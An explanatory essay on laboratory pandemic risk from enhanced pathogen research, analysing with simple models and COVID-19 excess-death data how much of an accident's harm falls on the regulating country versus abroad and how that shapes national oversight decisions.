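# Why pandemic risk from laboratories is only partly external to the country that regulates them

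## What laboratory pandemic risk is and who bears it

Laboratory pandemic risk is the chance that a pathogen under study in a laboratory infects someone, spreads beyond the building and causes a pandemic. Only a small part of research on microbes carries this risk. The concern is with potential pandemic pathogens. The 2014 paper *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* defines these by four characteristics: they spread efficiently between people or probably would, they cause serious disease, existing immunity in the population does not limit their spread, and they differ genetically from the pathogens now in circulation. Such pathogens occasionally arise in nature, and a few laboratories make them deliberately to study them.

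Enhanced pathogen research is work that makes a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. It is commonly called "gain-of-function research", which the bioethicist Selgelid (2016) defines in *Gain-of-Function Research* as experiments that aim or are expected to increase a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The current definition of the United States Government (2026) adds resistance to vaccines, drugs and detection. The common name is too broad. The biosecurity analyst Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that "gain of function" strictly means any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger property, that most such mutations have nothing to do with pandemics, and that the ambiguity muddled American policy debate for a decade.

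The best-known case is a pair of experiments with H5N1 avian influenza. By 2011 this virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds, but it did not spread from person to person. To find out whether it could evolve to do so, two teams altered the virus until it travelled through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model influenza transmission in humans. The results suggested that H5N1 could evolve to spread between people. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

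The United States health department had funded both projects, and in late 2011 American officials asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, how to handle the draft papers. The panel had no legal power over publication. According to Epstein, it first recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself, by a unanimous vote on one revised paper and a vote of 12 to 6 on the other. Both papers appeared in full that year. The affair also showed that the United States had no general policy on research that creates or enhances pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

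Advocates of the ferret experiments argued that the work would help health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses early and help developers prepare vaccines. Critics doubted both benefits, and the dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a good way to measure the value of research in advance. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, note that an independent assessment, which the American government commissioned from the firm Gryphon Scientific, put numbers on the accident risk but described the benefits only in words. They also report that critics faulted the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus for promising vague future benefits, but that, by those scientists' own account, the work may have helped in managing the 2009 influenza pandemic.

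Epstein adds that studying an enhanced pathogen prepares the world for a disease only if nature might produce something like it. If the pathogen would almost certainly never arise outside the laboratory, the research protects people against a threat that only the research could create.

### From an accident to a pandemic

An accident can begin when a worker catches the pathogen and carries it out of the building, or when infectious material escapes by itself. Foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped at Pirbright in England in 2007 because drains were badly maintained. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a University of Birmingham laboratory in the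 late 1970s and laboratory infections in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing with SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003. These events killed few people. After the Singapore infection, health officials identified 84 contacts, quarantined 25 of them at home and found no further cases.

SARS was easier to contain than influenza would be, because people without symptoms hardly spread it and its incubation period of up to ten days gives contact tracers time. Influenza incubates for one or two days, and people without symptoms may account for as much as half of its spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) simulates an escape that starts with one infected worker at a laboratory in the Netherlands and spreads from person to person through households, schools and workplaces. The outcome depends heavily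 on the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity.

In the model, the escape may go unnoticed if nobody detects the first cases among laboratory staff and their households while the virus passes to strangers through chance contact. For reproduction numbers above 1.5, Merler and colleagues put the probability of this as high as 5% if health officials find 60% of infected close contacts, and as high as 15% if they find only 40%. An undetected epidemic infected about half of the simulated population on average, which is a first hint that the country around the laboratory would suffer substantial harm.

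Containment can also fail after someone raises the alarm. In the model, with the laboratory isolated, households in quarantine, contacts traced and nearby schools closed, fewer than one escape in ten led to an outbreak when the reproduction number was below 1.5. Outbreaks were much more likely at 1.8, a common estimate for the 1918 influenza. Location also mattered. Rotterdam was the most favourable of the cities compared, and for the less transmissible viruses a rural laboratory was several times less likely than an urban one to start an outbreak. The model leaves out vaccines and mass treatment with antiviral drugs, so it may somewhat overstate the risk for a rich country with large drug stocks.

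Cohen and colleagues ran a similar exercise for a virus like the early form of SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19. They placed one infected worker in a network of 20 laboratory staff and 980 other residents. Without routine testing of staff, 42% of the simulations reached 50 infections within 100 days. Weekly testing lowered this to 20–30%, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected staff were isolated. The network is too small to show whether an outbreak of 50 infections would grow into a pandemic. Both models also begin after the accident, and the chance of such an accident in a given laboratory in a given year is small and disputed.

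The ferret experiments were done at an enhanced version of biosafety level 3, and some critics wanted level 4, the strictest. According to Selgelid, defenders replied that the extra precautions, which included vaccinating staff against H5N1, made the conditions equivalent in practice. Some people also worried that publication would lead others to repeat similar work under weaker oversight, possibly in other countries.

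### Two layers of harm to others

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity, as when a factory pollutes a river. Farquhar and colleagues apply the idea to pathogen research, where researchers and funders decide but the harm from an accident falls on laboratory workers and on members of the public in any country. The Pirbright outbreak was a small-scale example. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Prosecutors could not recover damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Economic theory predicts that people who do not bear the risks of their decisions will take more risk than is best for society.

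Routine testing is a plausible example. It looks effective in the model above, but it is not standard practice in high-containment laboratories. Cohen and colleagues report that managers may worry about cost, disruption and false alarms, and that risk assessments do not always give enough weight to the danger to society, as opposed to staff. A laboratory that had to pay for an outbreak in the surrounding city would probably be more willing to pay for weekly tests.

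Benefits can also be external. If the research leads to a better vaccine, people who had no part in the work gain, and many of them may live abroad.

Deciding who should regulate laboratories requires separating the harm an accident does to the rest of the country from the harm it does abroad. Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident would do 100 units of harm, of which 1 falls on the laboratory and its staff, 19 on the rest of the country and 80 on people abroad. A laboratory left to itself would consider only 1 unit, while a government that looks after all its own residents would consider 20, and someone who counted everybody equally would consider all 100. If the government makes the laboratory act as though it bore all 20 units, the laboratory will take full account of the harm to the rest of the country but still ignore the 80 units that fall on people abroad.

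A national regulator exists to make the domestic correction. The argument assumes it has no mandate to make the foreign one, which is a fair simplification. Regulators answer to their own governments, which answer to their own voters, and no world authority backs them up. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) found no international regulations or guidelines for deciding whether a project on such a pathogen should go ahead. Real policies don't fit the simplification exactly. The one that the United States Government issued in July 2026 rests mainly on danger to Americans and to national security, but it also encourages a worldwide end to the research it considers most dangerous.

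Governments have several tools for the domestic correction. They can attach conditions to research funding or withhold it, and they can set biosafety rules for buildings, equipment and training. They can require a licence, as the American Select Agent Program does for laboratories that hold certain dangerous microbes, such as anthrax. They can also make laboratories liable for the damage they cause and require them to insure against it, since few universities could pay for a catastrophe from their own assets. Coverage is patchy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance in the United States that leaves most privately funded work outside federal policy. In Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*, Epstein argues for a law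 against doing such work without oversight, partly so that the police could investigate it.

### The argument and the view it answers

A pandemic that starts in a laboratory also harms the country that approved the work, so even a government that cares only about its own residents has to weigh part of the harm. If the possible pandemic is bad enough, that part alone may outweigh what the country gains from the research. Strict control would then be in the national interest even without counting the harm abroad.

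A common view, correct but incomplete, is that enhanced pathogen research endangers everyone, not just the country that approves it. In *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*, Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues (2023) told the White House that such research could harm all Americans, who have not consented to the risk. They added that the world's population also has a legitimate interest in protection, because a dangerous pathogen can cross borders. Selgelid goes further, arguing that whether such research is ethically acceptable depends partly on whether other countries accept it and partly on whether the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit.

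Four of the people behind the 2023 submission also helped write the best-known policy proposal of the period, "Strengthen Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens", published in *Science* in December 2022. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center Faculty Contribute to Commentary Published in Science* (2022) lists the proposal's recommendations, which include reviewing work on a wider range of pathogens and applying rules to every institution that does such work. Stanford CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens* adds that the proposal called for independent, government-led assessments of risk and benefit before a project could proceed. Its writers addressed the recommendations to the American government and hoped that good American rules would inspire other countries, few of which had policies that fully managed the problem.

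This argument is compatible with foreigners being in danger and with that danger mattering morally. But the fact that everyone is at risk does not make the risk external to the country that decides, or mean that only altruism or a treaty could lead a government to be strict, though both are easy to assume. Inglesby and colleagues assume neither in their submission. They begin with the interest of the American public and then turn to the rest of the world.

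How far the argument goes depends on how much of the harm would fall at home, and on whether that share is enough to justify strict control when weighed against the benefits of the research and the low odds of an accident. Whether governments act as if they had counted the harm to their own people is a separate question. The last question is whether catastrophic risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) divides between home and abroad in the same way.

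## Comparing the national calculation with the global one

A national calculation counts only the costs and benefits to the country's own residents, while a global one counts those to everyone equally. A government that relies on the national calculation ignores the harm that a laboratory pandemic would do abroad, but this does not always change its decision. Simple algebra shows when it does, and by how much.

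### Approving a project

Suppose a project is worth B to the world and has probability p of causing a pandemic that does harm H. To express B and H in money, analysts can convert deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The world gains from the project if B exceeds the expected harm, pH.

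The country counts only its own share of the benefit and harm. Let b, the home share of benefit, be the fraction of the research's benefit that goes to the regulating country, and let s, the home share of harm, be the fraction of the expected harm that falls on its population. The country gains if bB exceeds spH, or equivalently if B exceeds pH multiplied by s/b. The two shares therefore affect the decision only through their ratio.

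As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 and the harm would be $10 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion.

When a country's share of the benefit (b) equals its share of the harm (s), the national calculation gives the same answer as the global one, however small the shares are. A country that would suffer 4% of the harm and receive 4% of the benefit overlooks 96% of each, which leaves the ratio of benefit to harm unchanged.

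When a country's share of the benefit (b) is larger than its share of the harm (s), the country is too permissive. Suppose a project has a benefit of $300 million and an expected harm of $1 billion worldwide, so the world should refuse it. If half the benefit but only 4% of the harm falls at home, the country expects to gain $150 million and lose $40 million, so it approves. If 25% of the harm fell at home, the country would expect to lose $250 million and would refuse out of self-interest alone.

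When a country's share of the benefit (b) is smaller than its share of the harm (s), its rules are stricter than is best for the world. A project with $2 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm would leave the world $1 billion better off. But a country that receives 10% of the benefit and would suffer 25% of the harm expects to gain $200 million and lose $250 million, so it turns the project down. A country's share of the benefit can be this small because other countries also use the knowledge and vaccines that come from its research.

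It is hard to know which case describes enhanced pathogen research. Jobs, patents and scientific prestige mostly stay at home, and a country that makes a vaccine can serve its own people first. Published warnings about dangerous mutations, however, help everyone. Because the value of the research is disputed, nobody can be confident about how it is divided between countries. But anyone who argues that countries approve too many projects because the harm falls abroad also has to show that a smaller share of the benefit falls there.

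In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (2016), Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie proposed including the pH term, a project's expected damage, in its budget. An independent assessor would estimate the damage. Funders would still judge the science, but a dangerous project would appear more expensive than a safe one of similar merit. The laboratory would either buy compulsory insurance, with liability for accidents even where nobody was negligent, or pay a charge to a public body.

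The proposal does not separate harm at home from harm abroad, though it raises the question of whether a country should keep the money or share it internationally. The answer matters more to the government than to the laboratory, which pays the same amount either way. If the national treasury keeps the payment, the money only moves within the country, which still bears none of the cost of the foreign harm. A selfish government would then have no reason to set the charge as high as pH. Paying the foreign part to people abroad would make that harm a national cost. But unless foreigners also paid for their part of the benefit, the government would compare only a fraction of the benefit with all of the harm, and would regulate too strictly.

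Insurance has a further limit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that a bad pandemic would bankrupt even the largest insurers, and they suggest capping liability at a fixed sum. With a cap of, say, $100 billion, a laboratory that might cause $10 trillion of harm would be liable for only 1% of it. A large country's government would count more than that even if it considered only harm to its own residents.

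### Deciding how much to spend on safety

Governments also decide how safe an approved project has to be. The home share matters by itself in this decision, because the country usually pays the whole cost of its precautions but receives only part of the protection.

Suppose that without extra precautions a laboratory has probability p₀ of causing a pandemic in a year. It can buy x units of precaution at a cost of c each, and these reduce the probability to p₀·exp(−kx), where k measures how well the precautions work. With this exponential form, every halving of the risk costs the same amount. The country wants to minimise the sum of what it spends and what it expects to lose:

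cx + sH·p₀·exp(−kx)

It should keep spending until one more unit costs as much as it saves, which happens when

c = ksH·p₀·exp(−kx)

The term p₀·exp(−kx) is the residual risk, the probability of disaster that remains after the chosen precautions. Rearranging gives a residual risk of c/(ksH) for the country. The global calculation is the same with s equal to 1, so the best residual risk for the world is c/(kH). The country therefore accepts 1/s times the residual risk that is best for the world.

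With s = 0.04, the country accepts 25 times the risk that would be best for the world, so it would have to halve the risk about 4.6 times to reach that level. With s = 0.25, it accepts 4 times the best level and would have to halve the risk twice.

The table continues the invented example, with an assumed cost of $1 million a year for each halving. Risks are per laboratory-year, which is one laboratory doing a given kind of work for one year.

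| Basis for the decision | Yearly spending on precautions | Residual risk per laboratory-year | Expected yearly harm worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $0 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| National calculation, s = 0.04 | $4.8 million | 1 in 277,000 | $36 million |
| National calculation, s = 0.25 | $7.4 million | 1 in 1.7 million | $5.8 million |
| Global calculation | $9.4 million | 1 in 6.9 million | $1.4 million |

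The country with a 4% share spends about half of what would be best for the world and removes 96% of the expected harm, even though it counts only harm to its own people. Another $4.6 million of precautions would prevent almost $35 million of expected harm each year, nearly all of it abroad. With a 25% share, the loss from underspending is much smaller, because another $2 million would prevent a little over $4 million of harm.

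These ratios depend on the assumption that the tenth halving of risk costs no more than the first. Laboratories would probably take the cheapest precautions first, so later ones would cost more. If risk instead falls in inverse proportion to spending, so that each halving requires doubling the whole safety budget, the same method gives a residual risk 1/√s times the global optimum. That is 5 times the optimum for a 4% share and twice the optimum for a 25% share. The figure of 25 is therefore probably too high.

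Precautions can also set back research rather than require spending, for instance by delaying experiments. The country then bears only its share b of the loss, and the residual risk it accepts is b/s times the global optimum. If b equals s, the distortion disappears, as in the approval decision.

A country spends nothing if the starting risk is already below c/(ksH), the level at which it would stop spending. In the example, that level is 1 in 277,000 for a country with a 4% share. If a laboratory began with a risk of 1 in a million, the national calculation would justify no spending on precautions, while the global one would justify $2.8 million a year. The country would then accept about 7 times the best risk for the world, rather than 25 times, because the laboratory was already fairly safe.

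### Measures that a government either takes or does not

Many precautions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to require weekly testing of laboratory staff or ban a type of experiment. Suppose that a measure would prevent $100 million of expected harm worldwide each year. For a country that would bear 4% of that harm, the home benefit is $4 million a year.

The country makes the wrong choice only if the measure's cost lies between the home benefit and the global benefit, here between $4 million and $100 million. At $1 million, the measure is worth adopting for both the country and the world, and at $150 million it is worth adopting for neither. At $20 million, the country would reject it even though the global benefit exceeds the cost. With a 25% share of the global benefit, the country would gain $25 million and would adopt the $20 million measure.

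Weekly staff testing, which made outbreaks less likely in simulations by Cohen and colleagues, gives an idea of where a real measure might fall. Suppose it cuts the risk of a pandemic by a third. At an assumed $100 per test, testing the 20 staff in their model would cost about $104,000 a year. With the accident figures used above, the home benefit for a country with a 4% share would be about $13 million. If the starting risk were a hundred times lower, the benefit would be about $130,000, which is still more than the tests would cost. This leaves out disruption and false alarms, which could cost more than the tests. But if those costs are moderate, a government that counted only the benefits to its own country would still require testing, and a failure to require it would need some other explanation.

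Even if laboratory risk is only partly external, whether the external part matters depends on the measure. If a measure is cheap enough, the harm it prevents at home justifies it, and the harm it prevents abroad is a further reason to adopt it. The external part matters when a measure costs more than it is worth at home but less than it is worth to the world. It also matters when a government can adjust a laboratory's safety in small steps, because a government that weighs only harm at home will usually stop too early. Two people can agree on the share of harm that falls at home and still disagree about whether the distortion is serious, because they have different measures in mind.

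### Giving some weight to harm abroad

Governments probably give some weight to harm in other countries. Voters may care about people abroad, and a government may fear retaliation or damage to its reputation if one of its laboratories causes a pandemic. Let w be the weight that the government gives to foreign harm relative to harm at home, so that w is 0 in the national calculation and 1 in the global one. With w = 0.1, the government counts $10 of harm abroad as $1 of harm at home.

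The effective share is then s + w(1−s), because the government counts all of the home share and a fraction w of the rest. For s = 0.04 and w = 0.1, the effective share is 0.136, and the residual risk falls from 25 times the global optimum to about 7 times. In the example from the table, the government would raise its spending from $4.8 million to $6.6 million a year, and the expected harm worldwide would fall from $36 million to about $11 million.

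Even a little concern for foreigners, whatever the motive, can greatly reduce the risk a country accepts if that country would suffer only a small share of the harm. A country with a 1% share accepts 100 times the optimal risk if it gives foreign harm no weight, but only about 9 times if w is 0.1. For a country with a 25% share, the same weight lowers the ratio from 4 to about 3.

The motives may not work equally well, though. A government that cares about foreigners should count part of what they gain from the research as well as part of the harm they suffer. In the earlier case, where half the benefit and 4% of the harm fell at home, giving foreign benefits and harms a weight of 0.1 raises the share of the benefit that the government counts from 50% to 55%, and the share of the harm from 4% to 13.6%. The government would then refuse projects worth less than about $250 million, up from $80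 million. It would still approve the $300 million project that does more harm than good.

Fear of retaliation applies only to harm, and it depends on other countries finding out where a pandemic began. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect that a disaster caused by misused research would often be difficult to trace to a specific project. An accident may be easier to trace, but a government that expects the origin to remain in doubt has less reason to fear blame.

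### Ord's argument about global public goods

The best-known argument that countries neglect risks of this kind comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord begins with public goods such as clean air, which benefits everyone in the area without one person's benefit reducing another's. Markets supply too little of such goods because people can enjoy them without paying. Governments usually solve this problem by funding or managing the goods.

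Protection from existential risk is a public good too, but its beneficiaries live all over the world, so national governments are tempted to leave it to others, as individuals are with clean air. Ord's example is the United Kingdom, which has about 70 million people, less than 1% of the world's population. If it acted alone, it would pay the whole cost and receive about a hundredth of the benefit. Even a well-informed government that served its citizens' long-term interests would therefore undervalue protection by a factor of 100. Ord puts the factor at 50 for Russia, 20 for the United States and 5 for China.

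Ord's factor of 20 for the United States corresponds to a home share of 0.05. Americans make up a little over 4% of the world's population, so an exact population share would give a factor of about 24, but Ord's rounding doesn't matter for his purpose. His method assumes that a catastrophe harms every country in proportion to its population, which is reasonable for human extinction. A pandemic that most people survive might not harm countries in that proportion, so the home share for laboratory accidents needs a separate estimate.

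Ord adds that the same mechanism leads to too much risk as well as too little protection. Since British citizens would suffer only about 1% of the damage, their government has less reason to avoid policies that create risk. This part of the argument applies most directly to a country deciding whether to license a dangerous experiment, but it leaves out the benefits of the risky activity. As the approval rule shows, those benefits may also go largely abroad, in which case the government may not be too permissive.

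Before the book appeared, a 2017 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Ord worked, had described disaster risk reduction as a global public good in which individual nations tend to underinvest. A recent version of the argument appears in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh. He describes the problem as a gap between the social benefit of one more unit of protection and the smaller private benefit to whoever pays for it. Each government, he argues, has reason to hope that others will pay for safer laboratories. Leigh also separates two ways of lowering the risk, restraining dangerous capabilities and building better defences. A country that restrains its own laboratories gives up some research, so the share of the benefit it receives at home matters more than when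 it funds a defence such as disease surveillance.

The public-good argument shows that a government will tend to buy too little protection, but the size of the shortfall depends on what protection costs and how well it works. A government that values protection at a twentieth of its worth to the world will not necessarily buy a twentieth as much. In the example above, a country that valued protection at a twenty-fifth of its worth still bought half as much as the world would want. If a measure is cheap and can only be taken or not taken, the government may do exactly what the world would want.

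The same figures show why countries might agree to do better and why an agreement would be fragile. Suppose there are 25 identical countries, each with one laboratory like the one in the table, and each suffers 4% of the harm from any pandemic. If all of them follow the national calculation, each spends $4.8 million a year on its own laboratory and expects to lose $36 million a year, its 4% share of the harm from all 25 laboratories. If all of them follow the global calculation, each spends $9.4 million a year and expects to lose $1.4 million. Every country is then about $30 million a year better off, so the agreement is in each country's selfish interest.

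But a country that broke the agreement while the others kept to it would save $4.6 million on precautions and add only $1.4 million to its own expected losses. Ord and Leigh both worry about this kind of free-riding. Ord also points out that the world has no effective body to manage existential risk, which slows any response and makes it easier for one unwilling country to block a common effort.

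A government therefore wants its own laboratories to be safe up to the point where the benefit at home no longer covers the cost, but it wants other countries' laboratories to be as safe as possible. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, includes research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who make the point that better biosecurity in other countries reduces the pandemic risk to Britain. A government that presses others to be strict may therefore be acting out of concern for its own people rather than for foreigners, so such pressure is weak evidence of a high w.

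### A small share and a small stake

A country's stake in a pandemic is sH, the amount of harm it would suffer, which can be enormous even when its share of the total, s, is small. People often mistake a small share for a small stake. If a pandemic killed 100 million people and a country suffered 4% of the deaths, it would lose 4 million people. A chemical accident that killed 1,000 people, all of them in that country, would have a home share of 100% but kill 4,000 times fewer of its people. Most people would expect the government to take more care over the pandemic, unless it was much less likely.

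Ord argues in his book that the British government will undervalue protection by a factor of 100. In his evidence to the inquiry, he said that British citizens had "uniquely high stakes", because an existential catastrophe would destroy both their country's present and its future. He asked the government to spend £8.26 million a year on managing extreme risks, arguing that better management could be expected to save millions of lives and billions of pounds. These positions are consistent because, although the United Kingdom would receive only about 1% of the benefit of preventing an existential catastrophe, 1% of a benefit that large could easily be worth £8.26 million a year.

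Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, though he calls this a rough personal estimate and notes that other experts will differ. The estimate covers more than laboratory accidents, and an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. If one did kill everyone, and if the risk were the same every year, a country of 70 million people, about 1% of the world's population, could expect to lose about 23,000 residents a year on average. If Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high, the expected loss would still be about 230 a year.

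The distortion remains even when the country's stake is large in absolute terms. If H doubles, the residual risk that the country accepts halves, and so does the residual risk that would be best for the world. The country becomes stricter, but with a 4% share of the harm it still accepts 25 times the risk that the global calculation would allow.

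## Estimating the share of harm that falls at home

The home shares of 4% and 25% in the earlier examples were assumptions. An analyst can estimate the home share of harm, s, by counting people, counting deaths or valuing the harm in money. For the United States, the estimates range from about 4% to 43%, depending on the method.

Counting people, as Ord did, is the simplest method, because it needs only a country's share of the world's population. The other two methods need data from a real pandemic, and COVID-19 is the best measured so far. Scientists and governments still dispute whether it came from a laboratory or from animals, but its origin does not matter for estimating how a pandemic's harm divides between countries.

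### Counting deaths

By September 2026, countries had reported about 7.1 million deaths from COVID-19. This is far below the true number, because many countries tested few people or lacked good death records. Statisticians therefore also estimate excess deaths, which are how many more people died than would be expected in normal times. Excess deaths include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, and people who died of other causes because hospitals were overwhelmed.

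In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimate that there were 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 2.74 times the number countries had reported to the World Health Organization (WHO) for those years. The table compares five countries' shares of the world's population, reported deaths and excess deaths. The last column divides a country's share of excess deaths by its share of population, so a value of 1 means the country had an excess death rate equal to the world average.

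| Country | Share of world population | Share of reported deaths, to September 2026 | Share of excess deaths, 2020–21 | Excess deaths relative to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.3% | 17% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| China | 18% | 1.7% | Below zero | Below zero |
| United Kingdom | 0.9% | 3.3% | About 1% | 1.2 |
| India | 18% | 7.5% | 32% | 1.8 |
| Netherlands | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.9 |

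The excess deaths for the United States and India come from Msemburi and colleagues. The Dutch and Chinese figures come from *Where Death Rates Rose the Most During the Pandemic*, a list of countries whose total for Russia agrees with that of Msemburi and colleagues. For the United Kingdom, the table approximates excess deaths with the official count at the end of 2021, about 149,000, because excess and reported deaths were fairly close in much of Western Europe. All these shares are provisional. The country figures in WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with COVID-19 (modelled estimates)* (2021) were revised in May 2023.

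The American share is 17% of reported deaths but 6% of excess deaths, mainly because the United States recorded its deaths better than most countries did. The two figures cover different periods, but this explains little of the gap, since Viscusi (2023) calculated in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* that the United States already had 16% of reported deaths at the end of 2021. By then it had reported about 847,000 deaths, and its excess deaths were about 932,000, only 10% more. Worldwide, reported deaths were little more than a third of excess deaths. Reported deaths therefore overstate the share of harm that fell on a country with good records.

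In India, by contrast, reported deaths understate the country's share. Indian officials have reported about 534,000 deaths, but Msemburi and colleagues estimate 4.74 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. Their estimate is uncertain, with a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million, because it relies on data from 17 of the country's 36 states and territories. If the figures for all other countries are right, India had between 25% and 39% of the world's excess deaths.

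China's figure is negative because about 52,000 fewer people died there in 2020 and 2021 than statisticians expected. Strict controls kept the virus from spreading for almost three years. After the government lifted them in December 2022, the virus spread quickly. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts that winter's toll at 1.41 million deaths. A systematic review, *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, found four national estimates, ranging from 0.71 to 1.87 million. The highest matches the one in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, which compares it with an official count of 60,000.

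China's share therefore depends on the period counted. WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) gives a world total of 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023. The estimates for China are about 3% to 8% of that total. This range is only a rough guide because it combines figures from different methods, but even the top of it is less than half of China's share of the world's population.

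For each of the other four countries, the share of excess deaths was within a factor of two of the share of population, so population share is a reasonable first estimate of s if nothing else is known about the pandemic. The error can be larger for a badly hit country such as Peru, which had about 0.4% of the world's people and 2% of its excess deaths, nearly five times the average rate. If Peru's rate is close to the worst a country can expect relative to others, the home share would be at most about 1% for the Netherlands and 21% for the United States.

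### Valuing the deaths in money

Viscusi converted reported deaths into money with the value of a statistical life. His starting point was $11.4 million for the United States, which he derived from the extra wages that American workers receive for dangerous jobs. For every other country he adjusted this value for income:

value in country i = $11.4 million × (income in country i / income in the United States)^ε

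Here ε is the income elasticity, which measures how strongly the value of a statistical life depends on income. Viscusi's main assumption is an elasticity of 1, which means that people in a country with a tenth of American income per head would pay a tenth as much for the same reduction in risk. The formula gives values of $8.8 million in the United Kingdom, $2.0 million in Brazil and $240,000 in Bangladesh.

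On this basis, the deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022 cost $29.4 trillion, of which $12.7 trillion, or 43%, fell on the United States. That share is the product of two figures: the United States had 16.8% of the reported deaths, and each American death was valued at 2.58 times the worldwide average of about $4.4 million.

Any rich country's share rises in this way, and rises further if the elasticity is above 1. Some economists prefer a higher elasticity for poor countries, arguing that people who spend most of their income on necessities can give up only a small part of it for safety. The American share is 48% with an elasticity of 1.2. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is 53%, because the value for Bangladesh drops to $40,000.

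Viscusi says these values measure what societies would pay to reduce risk, not the moral worth of anyone's life. Using the American value for every country would have put the worldwide cost at $75.8 trillion and the American share at 17%, the same as the United States' share of reported deaths.

The choice between these valuations changes s but not the American loss, which is $12.7 trillion in both cases. Valuing foreign lives by income raises the American share only by making the total, H, smaller, so it gives a selfish American government no extra reason to be strict. It does change the standard against which that government is judged. Under the spending rule in the previous section, a country accepts 1/s times the residual risk that would be best for the world, which is about 2.3 times for a share of 43% and 6 times for a share of 17%. A global calculation that counts everyone equally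 should give all deaths the same value, so the share of deaths fits it better than the 43%.

Viscusi's figure also relies on reported deaths, which are an incomplete count. He found that higher-income countries tended to report higher death rates, and suggests that better reporting may partly explain this. According to Msemburi and colleagues, more than half of all excess deaths occurred in lower-middle-income economies, where many deaths went unrecorded.

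A rough correction for unreported deaths is possible for 2020 and 2021. American excess deaths, at $11.4 million each, cost about $10.6 trillion. By Viscusi's figures, reported deaths in other countries cost $12.4 trillion. Another 9.3 million or so deaths outside the United States went unreported. The American share of the total is 42% if each of these is valued as low as a death in Bangladesh, and about 25% if each is valued as high as a death in Brazil. Much of the undercount was in India and other poor countries, so the share under this method probably lies between the two.

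These amounts leave out illness, lost schooling and lost output. Economic losses probably also fall heavily on rich countries, which have more output to lose and depend on trade with countries where the disease is still spreading. *The case for U.S. investment in global COVID-19 vaccinations*, by the aid organisation CARE, cites a study estimating that world output in 2021 could be as much as $9.2 trillion lower if rich countries vaccinated everyone at home while the rest of the world waited. Up to 49% of that loss would fall on advanced economies. This was a forecast of a bad case, and CARE used it to argue for more spending on vaccines abroad, so it is better evidence that such losses exist than of their size.

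### What raises or lowers the share

The country where a laboratory accident happens gets the least warning. Other countries would have at least a few weeks to close borders, prepare hospitals and learn which treatments work. This difference in warning should raise the share of harm that falls at home.

The effect may be small if the pathogen reaches every country long before a vaccine exists, since the country of origin then suffers much the same epidemic as everyone else, only sooner. A small country's home share also stays low because so few of the world's people live there. If the Netherlands lost people at three times the world's average rate, its home share would still be only about 0.7%.

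How well a country contains a disease can matter more than where the disease starts. China identified the first known cases of COVID-19, yet it had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021 combined. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* lists seven other places where this was true, including Japan, New Zealand, Taiwan and Iceland. Most are islands, which can control their borders more easily. The advantage was often temporary. Twenty countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, but only New Zealand and Barbados did in 2021.

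When a country protects itself well against a pandemic, a larger share of the harm falls abroad. Suppose that an accident in a laboratory experiment would start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, including 400,000 at home, so that the home share is 4%. If good containment halves the deaths at home and changes nothing elsewhere, 200,000 of 9.8 million deaths occur at home and the share drops to about 2%. The government then has only half as many deaths of its own people to weigh when it decides whether to allow the experiment. A government that trusts its own defences therefore has less self-interest in preventing the accident, and if it trusts them too much, it will underestimate even the harm at home.

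The home share should also include the harm done by containment. Counting only deaths makes China look almost unharmed in 2020 and 2021, but its people bore a heavy burden from the controls that kept deaths low, which included mass testing, compulsory quarantine and the closure of whole regions. A full measure of harm in money would therefore give a higher home share than the death figures do.

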